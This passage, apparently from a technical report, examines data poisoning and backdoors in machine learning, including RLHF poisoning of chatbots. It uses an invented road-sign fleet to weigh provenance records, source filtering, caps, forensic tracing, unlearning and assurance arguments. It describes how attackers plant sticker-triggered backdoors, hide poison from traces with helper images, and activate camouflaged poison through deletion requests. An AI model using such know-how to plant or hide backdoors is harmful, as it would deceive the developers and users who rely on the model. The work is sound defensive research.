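In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues designed an attack in which an annotator hired to rank a chatbot's answers moves malicious ones up the ranking. An authorised annotator will not necessarily succeed, though. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* found RLHF surprisingly robust to its attacks, and suggests this is because honest annotators often disagree, so the training method already has to tolerate many bad labels. Those experiments assumed that nobody was checking for adversarial labels, so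 a company that did check might do better still.

The three routes differ in how easily the company can bring in a second witness. For labels it is simple, because any worker can look at the same image. If three of the contractor's 50 workers label each image and the majority decides, a single bribed worker can never determine a label as long as the other two get it right. With five bribed workers and random assignment, the chance that at least two of them see a given image is

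( C(5,2) · 45 + C(5,3) ) / C(50,3) = 460 / 19,600 ≈ 2.3 per cent

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k workers from n. One worker acting alone under single labelling would spoil up to 2 per cent of the images, so three votes force the attacker to bribe five people for roughly the same effect. The labelling bill triples.

Another vehicle that happens to pass the same sign could provide a second image to check against the driver's. On a quiet road, none may pass before he removes the sticker. If one does, its image could settle whether a stop sign stands there, but the company has to compare the two images, which again means judging content.

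To guard against an insider, a second engineer could also sign the snapshot. The training job can verify that two different people signed, but not that the second one opened any of the images. If 500 images in a million are poisoned, a colleague who inspects 1,000 at random has about a 39 per cent chance of seeing at least one, and would still have to recognise it as poisoned.

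## Using records of origin to filter, trace and remove poisoned data

A signed record shows which images came from a driver's vehicle, so engineers can judge those images as a group, limit how many of them enter a snapshot, and find the others once one is suspected. It cannot show that the driver staged his stop signs, because an honest driver's record looks the same.

### Dropping the sources that make a model worse

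One poisoned image barely changes a model, so testing images one at a time reveals little. Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), a method that Nelson and colleagues developed for spam filters, works this way, training with and without each item. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), tested whole groups instead. They believed theirs was the first defence to use provenance for filtering out poison, and not only for investigating an attack afterwards. In the sign company, it would work like this:

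1. The company sets aside a trusted set of images that its own staff have collected or checked.
2. It chooses a provenance feature along which poison is likely to cluster, such as the vehicle, the camera software version or the labeller. It sorts the untrusted images into groups that share a value of that feature.
3. It trains one model on all the untrusted images and another on all of them except one group.
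4. It tests both models on the trusted set. If the model without the group scores higher, the company drops that group and moves on to the next.

The team simulated sensors that supplied data to a support vector machine, a simpler classifier than a modern neural network. One experiment used 1,000 artificial data points from ten legitimate devices and two malicious ones, and 200 of the points were poisoned. Without a defence, the poison lowered accuracy by 20 per cent on average. The filter needed at least 120 trusted points to help, but with 280 the model was almost as accurate as one trained without poison. In a second experiment, the model had to tell handwritten fours from zeros, and 150 trusted images were enough for a similar result. The filter beat an improved version of RONI in both experiments.

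Other results were more mixed. With 10 points from each device and a fifth of the devices compromised, filtering raised accuracy from 50.1 to 75.4 per cent, while perfect detection would have given 90.5 per cent. With 50 points from each device and a tenth of the devices compromised, filtering lowered accuracy from 85.8 to 83.4 per cent. The team warns that wrongly dropping a large honest group can do a lot of damage.

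The simulation was also easier to defend than a real fleet, because every compromised device sent only poisoned data. A careful malicious driver would hide five stickered signs among 45 ordinary ones.

### Filtering without trusted data

When a company has no data it trusts, Baracaldo and colleagues split each source's records at random between a training set and an evaluation set. To judge a source, they remove its records from both sets so that it cannot influence its own test.

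One team used 200 honest points in two classes, whose true boundary lay at 0, and 30 poisoned points from one source to illustrate why poisoned data should be removed from the evaluation set as well as the training set. The poison moved the model's boundary to 2.84. Removing the source's points from only the training set brought the boundary back to −0.20, but measured accuracy fell from 82 to 78 per cent because the source's points in the evaluation set still favoured the wrong boundary. When the team removed those points as well, accuracy rose to 93 per cent and the poison became visible. Without records of origin, nobody would know which evaluation points to remove.

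Two sources can still hide each other's poisoned data. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues simulated this in *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, a follow-up on networks of sensors. Device A's data pulled the model's decision boundary far from its true position, and device B's points lay between the true boundary and the false one. Removing A's data lowered accuracy from 89 to 78 per cent because the corrected boundary put B's points on the wrong side, so A's data appeared legitimate. With differently placed points, B could make another device's legitimate data appear poisoned.

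The proposed remedy is to recheck all the devices each time the filter catches one. B's points look like ordinary poison, so the filter should catch B and then, on the second pass, A. But the number of checks can grow with the square of the number of devices. For 20,000 vehicles that means up to 400 million checks, although the company could avoid some of these by starting with the vehicles whose images lie closest to the suspicious boundary.

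### Poison that does not lower the score

For the filter to work, poison has to come from a limited number of sources, and removing it has to improve measured performance. These conditions match the 2017 threat model, in which the attacker wants to reduce overall accuracy and cannot compromise every source.

The second premise is doubtful for a single vehicle, which contributes 0.005 per cent of the fleet's snapshot. Two training runs on identical data can differ by more than the effect of removing one vehicle's data. If the company dropped every vehicle whose removal improved the score, its choices would be close to random, and it could lose nearly half of its honest vehicles. Testing every vehicle would also take about 20,000 training runs a week.

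The follow-up paper deals with both problems. It first measures how much the score changes when known honest groups are added or removed, and uses that to set a threshold. Where there are many sources, it adds the one being tested to a random selection of 10 to 20 others, compares the models trained with and without it, and repeats this several times. With 15 other vehicles, the one being tested makes up around 6 per cent of the training data. If the company repeated the test five times for each vehicle, it would train on about 155 million images in total, against one million in a normal week. A threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest vehicles would still exclude 200 of them every week, and those may be the ones on remote roads whose signs the trusted set lacks.

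If the trusted set had no stop signs with yellow stickers, removing the malicious driver's images would not improve accuracy on that set, so even a perfect measurement of accuracy would not reveal the attack. The same is true of an attack aimed at a single input, such as one sign at one junction. The company could add stickered signs to the trusted set only if it already knew the trigger.

Testing data by source is less effective when an attacker spreads the poison across many accounts. If 250 vehicles each send one poisoned image among 50, no vehicle stands out, and dropping one vehicle leaves 249 poisoned images in place. Grouping the vehicles by something the attacker finds harder to vary can help. If the attacker registered all 250 with the same payment card, the company can test their images together, but it still needs a test that can detect the poison.

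### Caps on each source

A cap limits what a source can contribute whether or not anyone suspects it. If an attack needs T poisoned images and the company accepts at most c from each vehicle, the attacker needs

vehicles = T / c, rounded up

The simplest version of the sticker attack depends on labels that drivers enter. The fleet supplies 120,000 of these a week, an average of six per vehicle. Suppose the backdoor needs 250 of them, the number that was enough to produce gibberish in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

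| Weekly cap on driver labels per vehicle | Vehicles the attacker needs | Most driver labels the company can keep |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 120,000 |
| 10 | 25 | 120,000 |
| 5 | 50 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 125 | 40,000 |

A cap of 10 does the company little harm if few honest drivers exceed it, and an attacker working alone would then need to recruit accomplices or make an expensive purchase. A cap of 2 discards at least two thirds of the corrections. The cap also has to apply to the snapshot as a whole. If the company trained on a year of driver labels with a weekly cap of 2, each vehicle could supply 104, and three vehicles would be enough for the attack.

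Caps work best where identities are expensive. Enrolling 25 cars takes money, but the forums that Bursztein describes sell email accounts in bulk. If a chatbot company counted at most ten votes per account, the cap would be little obstacle to the attacker in the coin experiment, who would need only 20 accounts for his 200 upvotes.

A cap per vehicle also doesn't affect someone who puts stickers on public signs, because dozens of honest vehicles photograph them. The poisoned images of each sign come from the same place, not the same vehicle. If the company kept at most two images of any physical sign, the 40 stickered signs from the earlier example would contribute 80 images to the snapshot instead of 400.

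### From one misread sign back to the training images

Filters and caps act before training, while tracing happens afterwards and requires at least one input that the model got wrong because of the poison. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) built a tool that starts from such an input and searches for the training examples responsible.

They look for groups because poison works as a group. Influence functions, an established way of estimating how much each training example contributed to a prediction, found less than 69 per cent of the poison in a small test. On ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million pictures, the calculation had not finished after 15 days. The team's own method repeats three steps:

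1. It estimates how each training example affects the parameters of the model's last layer.
2. It sorts the examples into two clusters with similar effects.
3. It makes a copy of the model "unlearn" one cluster, by training it to give every answer equal probability on those examples while keeping its answers on the rest. It then compares how strongly the two models favour the wrong answer.

A cluster D₁ counts as innocent if

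loss( F(x), y ) ≥ loss( F⁻(x), y )

Here x is the misclassified image, y is the wrong answer, F is the original model and F⁻ is the copy that has unlearned D₁. A low loss means the model assigns a high probability to the wrong answer. Removing clean examples increases the poison's share of the data, so the loss should fall or stay the same. The method discards the clean cluster and divides the remaining data again, repeating this until it can discard no more.

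One test used a backdoor triggered by a yellow square. The original model's loss on the wrong answer was 0.09. Unlearning an innocent cluster lowered it to 0.02, while unlearning a poisoned one raised it to 6.91. Across all the main tests, at least 98.4 per cent of the examples the method flagged were poisoned (its precision), and it found at least 96.8 per cent of the poisoned examples (its recall). Traces on ImageNet, which is slightly larger than the fleet's snapshot, took about 2.4 to 3.4 hours on one graphics processor, depending on the attack.

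Some of the poisoned examples that the trace missed had little effect on the attack. In a test with real photographs of people wearing glasses as the trigger, the team removed only the missed examples and retrained the model. The attack's success fell by 0.08 per cent, compared with 1.02 per cent when they removed the same number of poisoned examples at random.

The method can also help establish whether poisoning caused an error. A model may misclassify a sign through ordinary error, or because someone altered the input to fool a clean model. In these cases, unlearning either cluster should affect the wrong answer, so neither cluster can be ruled out as a source of the error. Shan and colleagues tested the tool on hundreds of such errors, and it never identified the training data as the cause.

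By default, the backdoors in these tests made up 10 per cent of the training data, while 500 images are 0.05 per cent of the fleet's snapshot. Precision stayed high in attacks with fewer poisoned examples, but those attacks left the labels correct and mostly aimed at single images. A trace for the sticker backdoor might therefore work less well.

*Delta-Influence* (2024) returns to influence functions and uses them to find poison and to choose what a model should unlearn. *UTrace* (2024) applies tracing to private collaborative learning, in which several parties train a model together without showing one another their data.

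### Misleading the trace

Shan and colleagues also tested their method against an attacker who knew how the tracing worked. In one face recognition test, they altered the poisoned images so that their effect on the model resembled that of clean images. Tracing precision fell only to 95.9 per cent, while the attack's success rate dropped from 99.5 to 28.3 per cent. They also tried splitting the poison into two dissimilar clusters and combining two triggers in one input, with little effect on the trace.

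The attacker's most effective tactic was to add harmless "helper" images that filled the gap between the honest and poisoned clusters. With 10,000 of them, precision fell from 99.8 to 94.1 per cent. This 5.7-point drop is larger than the worst case given in the paper's overview, which is less than 4 per cent. The helpers also reduced the attack's success to 21 per cent, so the attacker gave up much of the attack's effectiveness for a modest drop in precision.

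A "false flag" attack, in which an attacker constructs an input whose misreading makes the trace point to an innocent supplier, could be more harmful. The team did not test this, but they expect it to be harder than an ordinary attack and to require access to the training data. They advise having a person confirm the result before anyone acts on it. They also point out that a trace identifies only training examples, so the company needs reliable, tamper-resistant records of origin to link those examples to a supplier.

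The company can tolerate more mistakes when it removes data than when it accuses people, because dropping a hundred clean images from a snapshot of a million makes almost no difference, while accusing an innocent driver may do him serious harm.

### Retraining without the poison

Once the company has identified the poisoned records, it can go back to a clean snapshot, retrain without them, or try to remove their influence from the existing model.

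The quickest way to recover from poisoning is to roll back. The company reissues an older model, or retrains on a snapshot of the data from before the attack, and loses whatever the model had learned since. To do this, it must know when the attack began and have kept the old snapshots.

Retraining without the identified records keeps the newer data. *Hard to Forget*, a paper on attacks against unlearning, points out that this removes the influence of those records completely but requires a lot of computation. That can make it impractical for a model that takes months to train. The sign company retrains every week anyway, so it needs only one extra run. If the poison came with the downloaded base model, retraining on a clean snapshot does not help, and the company has to replace the base model.

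The company must also find enough of the poison, which is harder. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) stresses that retraining fails when unidentified poison stays in the data, because the new model learns the trigger again. If 250 poisoned images are enough for the backdoor and the attacker placed 1,000, the company has to find more than three quarters of them. This is a good reason to drop everything from a suspect vehicle, not just the images the trace flagged.

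Deletion can even be part of the attack. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) describes camouflaged poisoning, in which an attacker adds poison together with other crafted examples that cancel its effect, and later activates the poison by asking the company to delete those other examples. An erasure request from one driver could therefore activate poisoned images that an accomplice sent months earlier, so the company should test a retrained model as carefully as a new one, even when it has only removed data.

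### Why unlearning is a poor substitute

Machine unlearning adjusts a finished model and aims to match the result of retraining with a fraction of the compute. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2024) tested leading methods under generous conditions, giving each one the exact set of poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the original training compute.

In one experiment, they poisoned 1,250 of the 50,000 pictures used to train an image classifier, with the aim of lowering its overall accuracy.

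| Treatment of the poisoned model | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Continue training on the clean pictures | 86.7% |
| SCRUB: stay close to the old model on clean pictures and move away from it on poisoned ones | 84.2% |
| Continue training only the last layers | 63.8% |
| Retrain only the last layers from scratch | 43.3% |
| Reverse the training steps on the poisoned pictures | 10% (random guessing) |
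| Retrain the whole model from scratch on clean pictures, with the same compute | 89.2% |

Two methods helped considerably, but starting again with the same amount of compute worked better than either, which leaves little reason to use them.

Attacks on particular inputs were harder to remove. For a language model with 355 million parameters that classified film reviews, the team flipped the labels of training reviews containing the word "Disney", and none of the methods tested removed the effect. On the image classifier, reversing the training steps partly removed a similar attack, but accuracy fell by well over 10 per cent.

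Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why poison is hard to undo. It seems to move a model's parameters further than ordinary data does, so undoing it takes more steps than the budget allows. It also seems to move them in a direction almost at right angles to the one in which clean data moves them, so further training on clean data hardly reverses it. This would help to explain why clean data does so little against a secret trigger. But they checked both ideas only on simple linear models.

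Later papers mostly accept the finding. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers use the term "machine unlearning" too loosely, and recommends using poisoning to test whether a method has removed an influence or only stopped a model from repeating certain text. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) found traces of deleted data even without poison. Unlearned models recognised slightly altered versions of the data more often than retrained models did.

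*MUBox* (2025) is more favourable, finding that some methods could repair an image classifier after an attacker had flipped labels, but that success depended strongly on the type of attack and its setting. Schoepf and Foster also report progress with a method for cases where the company has found only part of the poison. It lowered accuracy by 1.41 per cent on average, compared with 5.68 per cent for the method it builds on. The disagreement may come partly from the choice of attack, since Pawelczyk and colleagues say theirs were stronger than those in earlier work on incomplete identification. However, *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) describes existing methods as degrading rapidly once the company has identified less than 80 per cent of the manipulated data.

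The sign company can retrain in a week, so it does not need to rely on a method that might leave the backdoor in place.

### One incident in the fleet

Suppose that in week 36 the recogniser reads a stop sign with a sticker on it as "80 km/h". The driver overrides it, the vehicle uploads the image, and an engineer happens to notice the sticker. The company has kept every release and snapshot since week 31.

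The engineer first runs 100 photographs of stickered stop signs through the archived releases. The releases from weeks 31 to 33 classify nearly all the signs correctly, while those from weeks 34 to 36 misclassify most of them. The week 33 release therefore looks safe to return to.

She then runs a trace on the week 36 snapshot, and it flags 410 images. According to the lineage records, 400 came from 20 vehicles, and the other ten each came from a different vehicle. Colleagues inspect the images and find that all 400 show a yellow sticker and have a driver's label of "80 km/h". The other ten are ordinary photographs of faded signs.

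Next she traces the 20 vehicles through the earlier snapshots. They sent 40 stickered images in week 32 and 120 in week 33. The week 33 release had already been trained on poisoned data, but the effect was too small for the tests to detect. The company decides to reissue the week 31 release. Its vehicles reject old versions, so it has to sign the old files again under a new version number.

The lineage records also lead the engineer to a model that they had not thought of. The company had trained it on the week 35 snapshot to suggest labels to the contractor's staff, and it suggested 300,000 of the labels in week 36. The staff have to recheck those that involve stop signs or speed limits. The company then drops all 1,000 images that the 20 vehicles sent in week 36, retrains, and tests the result on stickered signs before release.

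Much of this depends on tracking the lineage of individual records. Suppose the company had recorded lineage only for batches of 50,000 images, grouped in order of arrival.

| Question | With a record for each image | With batches only |
|---|---|---|
| Which releases used the week 36 snapshot's images? | Known | Known |
| Which vehicles sent the 400 images? | 20 vehicles | Unknown |
| What else did those vehicles send? | Every image, week by week | Unknown |
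| When did the attack begin? | Week 32 | Only by searching every old snapshot for stickers |
| What can the company remove? | Everything from the 20 vehicles | The flagged images, or whole batches |

The trace would still work, because it examines the images and not their origin. But the company could not use sender records to find poisoned images that the trace had missed. If the 400 images arrived at random times, each of the 20 batches would hold about 20 of them, so removing every affected batch would mean throwing away the entire snapshot.

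Even complete records would not show who was to blame. The 20 drivers may have worked together, or someone may have copied the keys from their vehicles. Investigators would need evidence from outside the pipeline to find out.

The recovery also began four weeks after the first poisoned release, and only because a driver complained and somebody investigated. If the attacker had waited six months before using his stickers, and the company had deleted its snapshots after three months, the engineer would have known about the misread sign but would no longer have had the training data needed to trace the cause.

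## The assurance argument, premise by premise

The sign company's safety team might argue to an assessor that the training data for the weekly release is signed and tracked, so the model is not poisoned.

The conclusion does not follow without the further premise that nobody whose signature the company accepts has supplied malicious content. That premise is false, because the driver with the yellow stickers has supplied such content. The argument also assumes that poison can enter only through the training data, but a tampered library or a replaced model file can plant a backdoor without changing any record in the snapshot.

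The company can gather evidence about its libraries and model files, but signed records give it no evidence about the intentions of 20,000 drivers. An honest driver's records look the same as a malicious one's, so the company should claim less in its assurance argument.

### A claim the controls can support

A more defensible claim is that no party without authority over a listed source, label, tool or release step can alter the model undetected.

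Authority here means permission from the company. The company must list everyone who has it: the owners of 20,000 vehicles, the contractor's 50 workers, the publishers of the base model and of each library, the training platform's administrators, and the staff who approve snapshots and releases. The assessor can use the list to count the parties that the argument assumes are trustworthy.

"Undetected" has to mean undetected by checks that run before the release reaches the vehicles. If the company compares hashes only after an accident, it may discover an intruder's change, but the altered model will already be on the road.

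The claim also has to apply to each step separately, or it would exempt each of the 20,000 drivers from every check. A driver has authority over the images from his own car but not over the training code, so the company should still detect him if he changes the code.

Even this version is false in one case. Someone who puts yellow stickers on real 80 km/h signs has no authority over anything on the list, but he may still change what the model learns through the images that honest drivers send. The company should add the exception "other than by changing what a genuine source observes", so that the assessor can see that staged scenes need separate evidence.

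The NSA guidance has a similar aim. It recommends its signed, append-only database partly to help ensure that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data".

### Evidence and defeaters

The bounded claim depends on six narrower claims. Each needs its own evidence and has a defeater that is especially likely to undermine it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Most likely defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Every image came from an enrolled vehicle and has not changed since capture | Logs of signature checks at upload and during training, rejected uploads, key custody records | An attacker has copied keys from scrapped vehicles |
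| Every label came from the worker or driver on record | Signatures on labels and image hashes together, the contractor's login records | Workers share accounts |
| Every third-party component is the version its named publisher released | Publishers' signatures, hashes recorded during the run, rejected downloads | An attacker has hijacked a publisher's release process |
| Only approved code and inputs affected the training run | Provenance statement, code reviews, isolation tests | The run reads a cache that other jobs can write to |
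| Vehicles load only the model that this run produced | Signed manifest, logs of refused installations | The manifest omits a file that affects the output |
| The list of sources, tools and steps is complete | Comparison of the inventory with the files and network addresses the run used | An input bypasses the monitoring |

A log of a million successful checks is weak evidence by itself, because a broken check that accepts everything would produce the same log. Records of rejected items are more informative. In a fleet of 20,000 vehicles, some uploads should fail every week for innocent reasons such as expired certificates, so a week with no rejections needs explaining. The company should also report how often staff override a rejection. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how often such exceptions occur when they evaluate their promotion gate.

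The company can also test the checks by altering images on purpose. If a check misses a share *p* of altered images, the chance that it catches all *n* test images is

(1 − p)^n

If the check misses none of 300 test images, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that *p* is below 1 per cent, assuming that misses occur at random. But an attacker would look for a place where the check never runs, such as a folder of resized copies, so the company has to plant altered images everywhere it stores data.

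Key custody records should account for every key, including those the company no longer needs. Suppose the fleet has 20,000 enrolled vehicles but the server accepts 20,350 keys. The extra 350 may belong to scrapped or sold vehicles, and anyone holding those keys could send 17,500 validly signed images a week at the normal upload rate. Comparing the number of keys with the number of vehicles would reveal the discrepancy.

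Isolation tests need to imitate an attack. An engineer could start an ordinary experimental job and have it try to write to the release run's cache, read the signing key, and leave a program behind for the next run. All three attempts should fail. This test gives better evidence of isolation than a claim that the platform meets SLSA Build Level 3, because even security companies have misjudged a platform's level.

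The most serious defeater is an authorised process that runs an attacker's code, as in the TanStack compromise. A similar attack on the sign company would make the bounded claim false while most of the evidence for it still looked normal.

Under SLSA, the build level affects who belongs on the list of trusted parties. At Build Level 2, the recipient trusts every developer who can influence the build, while at Level 3 the recipient trusts the platform to keep those developers from falsifying the record. If the company's platform reaches only Level 2, the list has to include every engineer who can influence a release run, and perhaps every outsider whose code the run might execute.

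SLSA describes a verification summary, in which a trusted verifier checks the underlying statements and signs one overall result, so that an assessor doesn't have to recheck a million signatures each week. But the verifier can now make a false release look sound, so the company has to list and test it like the other tools.

### The eight routes

The next table marks each poisoning route as closed, narrowed or open. "Closed" means an attacker cannot use the route undetected if the stated condition holds. "Narrowed" means some versions of the attack still work, and "open" means a valid record gives the company no reason to reject the poison. The marks reflect only controls that record or authenticate, not content screening or caps.

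| Route | Main controls | Mark | Condition on which the mark depends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Malicious content from a genuine user or device | Signed uploads, lineage | Open | None. Lineage helps only once somebody suspects an image |
| 2. False or stolen identity | A signing key in each vehicle | Closed | Chips protect the keys, the company cancels old ones, and the server rejects unsigned or repeated uploads |
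| 3. Alteration in transit or storage | Signatures made at capture and at labelling | Closed | The training job checks the data it actually reads, including cached copies |
| 4. False labels from an authorised labeller | Signed labels, lineage | Open | None. The records identify the worker but not whether the label is right |
| 5. Substituted dataset or base model | Publisher's signature, fixed hashes, inventory | Narrowed | The download script expects a named publisher |
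| 6. Compromised code, dependencies or environment | Code review, build provenance, isolation, attested training | Narrowed | The platform really isolates release runs, and the company fixes its library versions |
| 7. Model replaced after training | Signed manifest, build provenance | Closed | The manifest covers every relevant file, vehicles check the signer and version, and nobody has taken over the signing job's login |
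| 8. Insider who approves poisoned material | Signatures on individual records, a second approver | Narrowed | The training job checks every record's own signature, and the insider cannot change that rule |

If a condition fails, the mark changes. For example, if the company accepts unsigned images from older vehicles, route 2 is marked as narrowed instead of closed. Route 5 can be closed to an impostor who uploads a lookalike model, but it is marked as narrowed because the chosen publisher may have planted the backdoor itself.

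Route 8 would be open if the company relied on the snapshot's signature alone. If the training job also requires a vehicle's signature on each image and a labeller's on each label, images that the engineer in charge slips into the snapshot will fail verification. The engineer would then need either an accomplice who can supply signed poisoned data or the ability to switch off the check. Combining the controls therefore helps, but not if the same engineer can change the verification code without review.

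Some of the remaining gaps need evidence that has nothing to do with provenance:

- **Route 1:** the company needs results from screening driver-labelled images and testing each release on altered signs, along with caps on what each vehicle and each physical sign can contribute.
- **Route 4:** it needs agreement rates between randomly assigned workers who label the same image, and each worker's score on images whose correct labels it already knows.

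The narrowed routes also need supporting evidence. Backdoor tests on the base model help check for an attack by a hostile publisher, and a second engineer's inspection of random images helps check for one by an insider. None of this evidence would prove that the recogniser contains no backdoor.

### What 98 per cent coverage leaves

A company may want to summarise its controls in one figure, such as "98 per cent of our training images are signed". In the invented fleet, that leaves 20,000 unsigned images among the weekly million. If an attack needs *T* poisoned images, the unsigned images could hold it this many times over:

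N · (1 − c) / T

where *N* is the number of images and *c* is the share that is signed. With *T* = 250, the result is 80.

Even full coverage doesn't keep out an attacker with genuine vehicles. At the average of 50 images a week, five vehicles also reach 250.

| Share of images signed | Unsigned images | Multiple of a 250-image attack | Genuine vehicles that could supply 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 20,000 | 80 | 5 |
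| 99.9% | 1,000 | 4 | 5 |
| 99.975% | 250 | 1 | 5 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The figure of 250 comes from experiments that made language models produce gibberish, so it is only illustrative here. A road-sign recogniser might need fewer poisoned images or many more. If it needed 2,500, the unsigned images at 98 per cent coverage would still be eight times that number, and 50 average vehicles could supply the same amount with valid signatures.

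The percentage also does not show which vehicles the unsigned images came from. The 20,000 unsigned images could be spread across the fleet or all come from 400 old vehicles that cannot sign. In the second case, an attacker knows which vehicles to imitate.

A constant coverage percentage becomes less reassuring as the fleet grows. If the fleet became ten times larger and coverage stayed at 98 per cent, there would be 200,000 unsigned images a week, and an attacker would have more unsigned images among which to hide poisoned ones.

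Training may also give some images more weight than others. Suppose engineers want the recogniser to work better on old cameras, so they train it on each unsigned image ten times as often as each signed one. The unsigned images are 2 per cent of the files but would make up about 17 per cent of what the model trains on. The Coalition for Secure AI guide recommends recording mixture weights cryptographically and including usage statistics in the dataset's manifest. An assessor needs both records to work out how much influence the unsigned data had.

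Finally, the percentage counts every image that carries a signature, even if the training job never checks it.

Counts are more useful than a percentage. The company could report how many unsigned images entered training, how many parties can add signed ones, the largest contribution from any one party, and the smallest number of parties that could together supply a given amount of poison.

It could also limit what a few vehicles can do to the model. A taxonomy of attacks and defences by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), describes certified defences that divide the training data into parts and combine models trained on each. Suppose the company assigns every vehicle permanently to one of 100 groups, trains a model on each group's images, and lets the 100 models vote. Each vehicle can then influence only one vote. If a sign gets 80 votes for "stop" and 20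 for "80 km/h", an attacker has to change 30 votes to force a tie, and five vehicles can change at most five votes.

Here provenance does contribute to a guarantee against malicious drivers, because the company has to know which vehicle sent each image. The guarantee fails if the 100 models share a poisoned base model, and it does not protect against a labeller who works across groups or someone who puts stickers on signs that hundreds of vehicles photograph. Each model would also learn from only about 10,000 images, which could make the recogniser less accurate, and the vehicles would have to run 100 models instead of one.

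### What guidance and law require

Official documents vary in how strictly they require provenance controls. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, uses the word "shall" for many of them. Organisations that follow it must keep an inventory of their assets and have tools to track, authenticate and version them. Developers must also publish hashes of any model components they share. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard.

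ETSI says these hashes let recipients verify a component's authenticity. That claim is too strong, because an intruder who replaces a model may be able to replace an unsigned hash too. ETSI does not ask for signatures in its provisions on documenting data and models.

The NSA guidance does recommend them, both for original datasets and for later revisions. It also suggests that buyers strongly consider requiring dataset and model suppliers to certify that their systems are free of known compromised data. A supplier who has never looked for poison can truthfully sign such a certificate, because it covers only known compromises. An assessor should ask how the supplier searched and what kinds of poison that search would have found.

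NIST describes its taxonomy as voluntary guidance. The taxonomy lists provenance and integrity attestation among several possible protections, and its discussion of general degradation places them after sanitisation, the removal of suspicious records. That order makes sense for a finished dataset, because a signature protects poisoned records as well as good ones. The sign company needs to sign its data at capture, to expose later tampering, and again after screening, to show which records passed.

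Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It calls for measures, where appropriate, against the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components, but does not prescribe provenance records or signatures. Its wording on resilience against "unauthorised third parties" fits an intruder in the cloud store better than an enrolled driver, who is authorised to send images. However, the separate reference to data poisoning is broad enough to include the driver.

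The documents do cover cases where harmful data comes through legitimate channels. NIST cites a case where someone submitted similar but not identical ransomware samples through a virus-sharing platform, and VirusTotal then misclassified that ransomware family. NIST also describes industrial plants' attack detectors, which retrain on data from the plants' own sensors. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during training can teach the detector to ignore a later attack.

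NIST calls targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against and cites an impossibility result for attacks on a whole subgroup of inputs. In the fleet, such a subgroup might be every sign of one older design. NIST also notes that sanitisation works better when poison makes up a relatively large fraction of the data.

ETSI has the provision closest to the fleet's weekly cycle. It requires developers to check and sanitise their data, and to do so again whenever they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. ETSI does not specify what the checks have to catch, so a company that removes only unreadable images could say it had checked its data. An assessor would therefore need to see how the checks perform against deliberately planted poison.

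The NSA guidance says companies should hold user feedback to the same security standards as other training data. It also warns that content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits, do not by themselves show whether the content is true. It is less careful where it recommends provenance checks to help ensure that only accurate and reliable data enters training, although those checks include fact-checking and cross-verification, which do examine content.

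Two other pieces of the guidance's advice could mislead the sign company. It suggests that gradual changes in a model's performance probably come from data drift, a natural change in the inputs, while abrupt ones suggest an attack. But a sticker backdoor may cause no visible change in performance, and an attacker can add poisoned images slowly over several weeks. The guidance also recommends adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, but this did not stop the backdoors in the later experiments that produced the figure of 250.

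| Document | Provenance or signing | Malicious data from genuine sources |
|---|---|---|
| NSA guidance | Recommends both | Recognises insiders and malicious edits to public pages, and sets the same security standards for user feedback |
| NIST taxonomy | Suggests provenance and integrity attestation | Recognises it through real incidents and research |
| ETSI standard | Requires tracking, version control and published hashes | Requires renewed checks when user feedback changes a model |
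| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Prescribes neither | Covers data poisoning generally, without singling out genuine sources |

### Fitting the argument into a safety case

Assessors usually expect a product that can cause accidents to have a safety case, which is an assurance argument about its safety in a particular operating context. Developers can use AMLAS, a method from the University of York, to write the machine learning part of the safety case. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain it in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* using a detector that finds road signs in video from a vehicle's camera, an example close to the invented fleet.

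AMLAS has six stages: defining the scope, setting requirements for the model, managing the data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces documents and a template for part of the argument. The templates use a standard diagram in which a claim branches into narrower claims until evidence supports each one. The diagram also shows the context and assumptions a claim depends on, so the company can record its exception for staged scenes there, and an assessor will see it.

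In the example, the detector must correctly find a stop sign in 95 per cent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. It must have a less than 1 per cent chance per frame of reporting a stop sign that does not exist, and the position it reports must be within 1.2 metres of the true one. Paterson and colleagues turn these requirements into a technical score that the model must reach in different conditions, including rain, fog, glare, and partly hidden or damaged signs.

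A backdoored model could meet such a requirement. Suppose the company applies the 95 per cent threshold to all its test frames together, and 1 per cent of them show a stop sign with a yellow sticker. The model misreads every one of those frames but gets 98 per cent of the others right. Its overall score is

0.99 × 98% ≈ 97%

which passes. Testing damaged or partly hidden signs separately might expose the backdoor, but only if some of those signs happened to have yellow stickers.

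AMLAS sets requirements for the relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness of data. Relevance means that the data represents the conditions in which the system will operate. Accuracy concerns errors and variation in collection, processing and labelling, and balance concerns the number of examples of each kind. Authenticity is not one of the four properties, but the data stage produces a log of how developers generated the data, and this log could hold signatures and lineage.

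Most poisoned data would violate one of these properties, but somebody has to notice the violation. If a stickered stop sign is labelled "80 km/h", the label is inaccurate whether the driver lied or made a mistake. The correctly labelled 80 km/h signs with stickers are harder to classify. A reviewer might catch them as a problem of balance, since one kind of sign has far more yellow stickers than the others, but only by comparing sticker counts across sign types.

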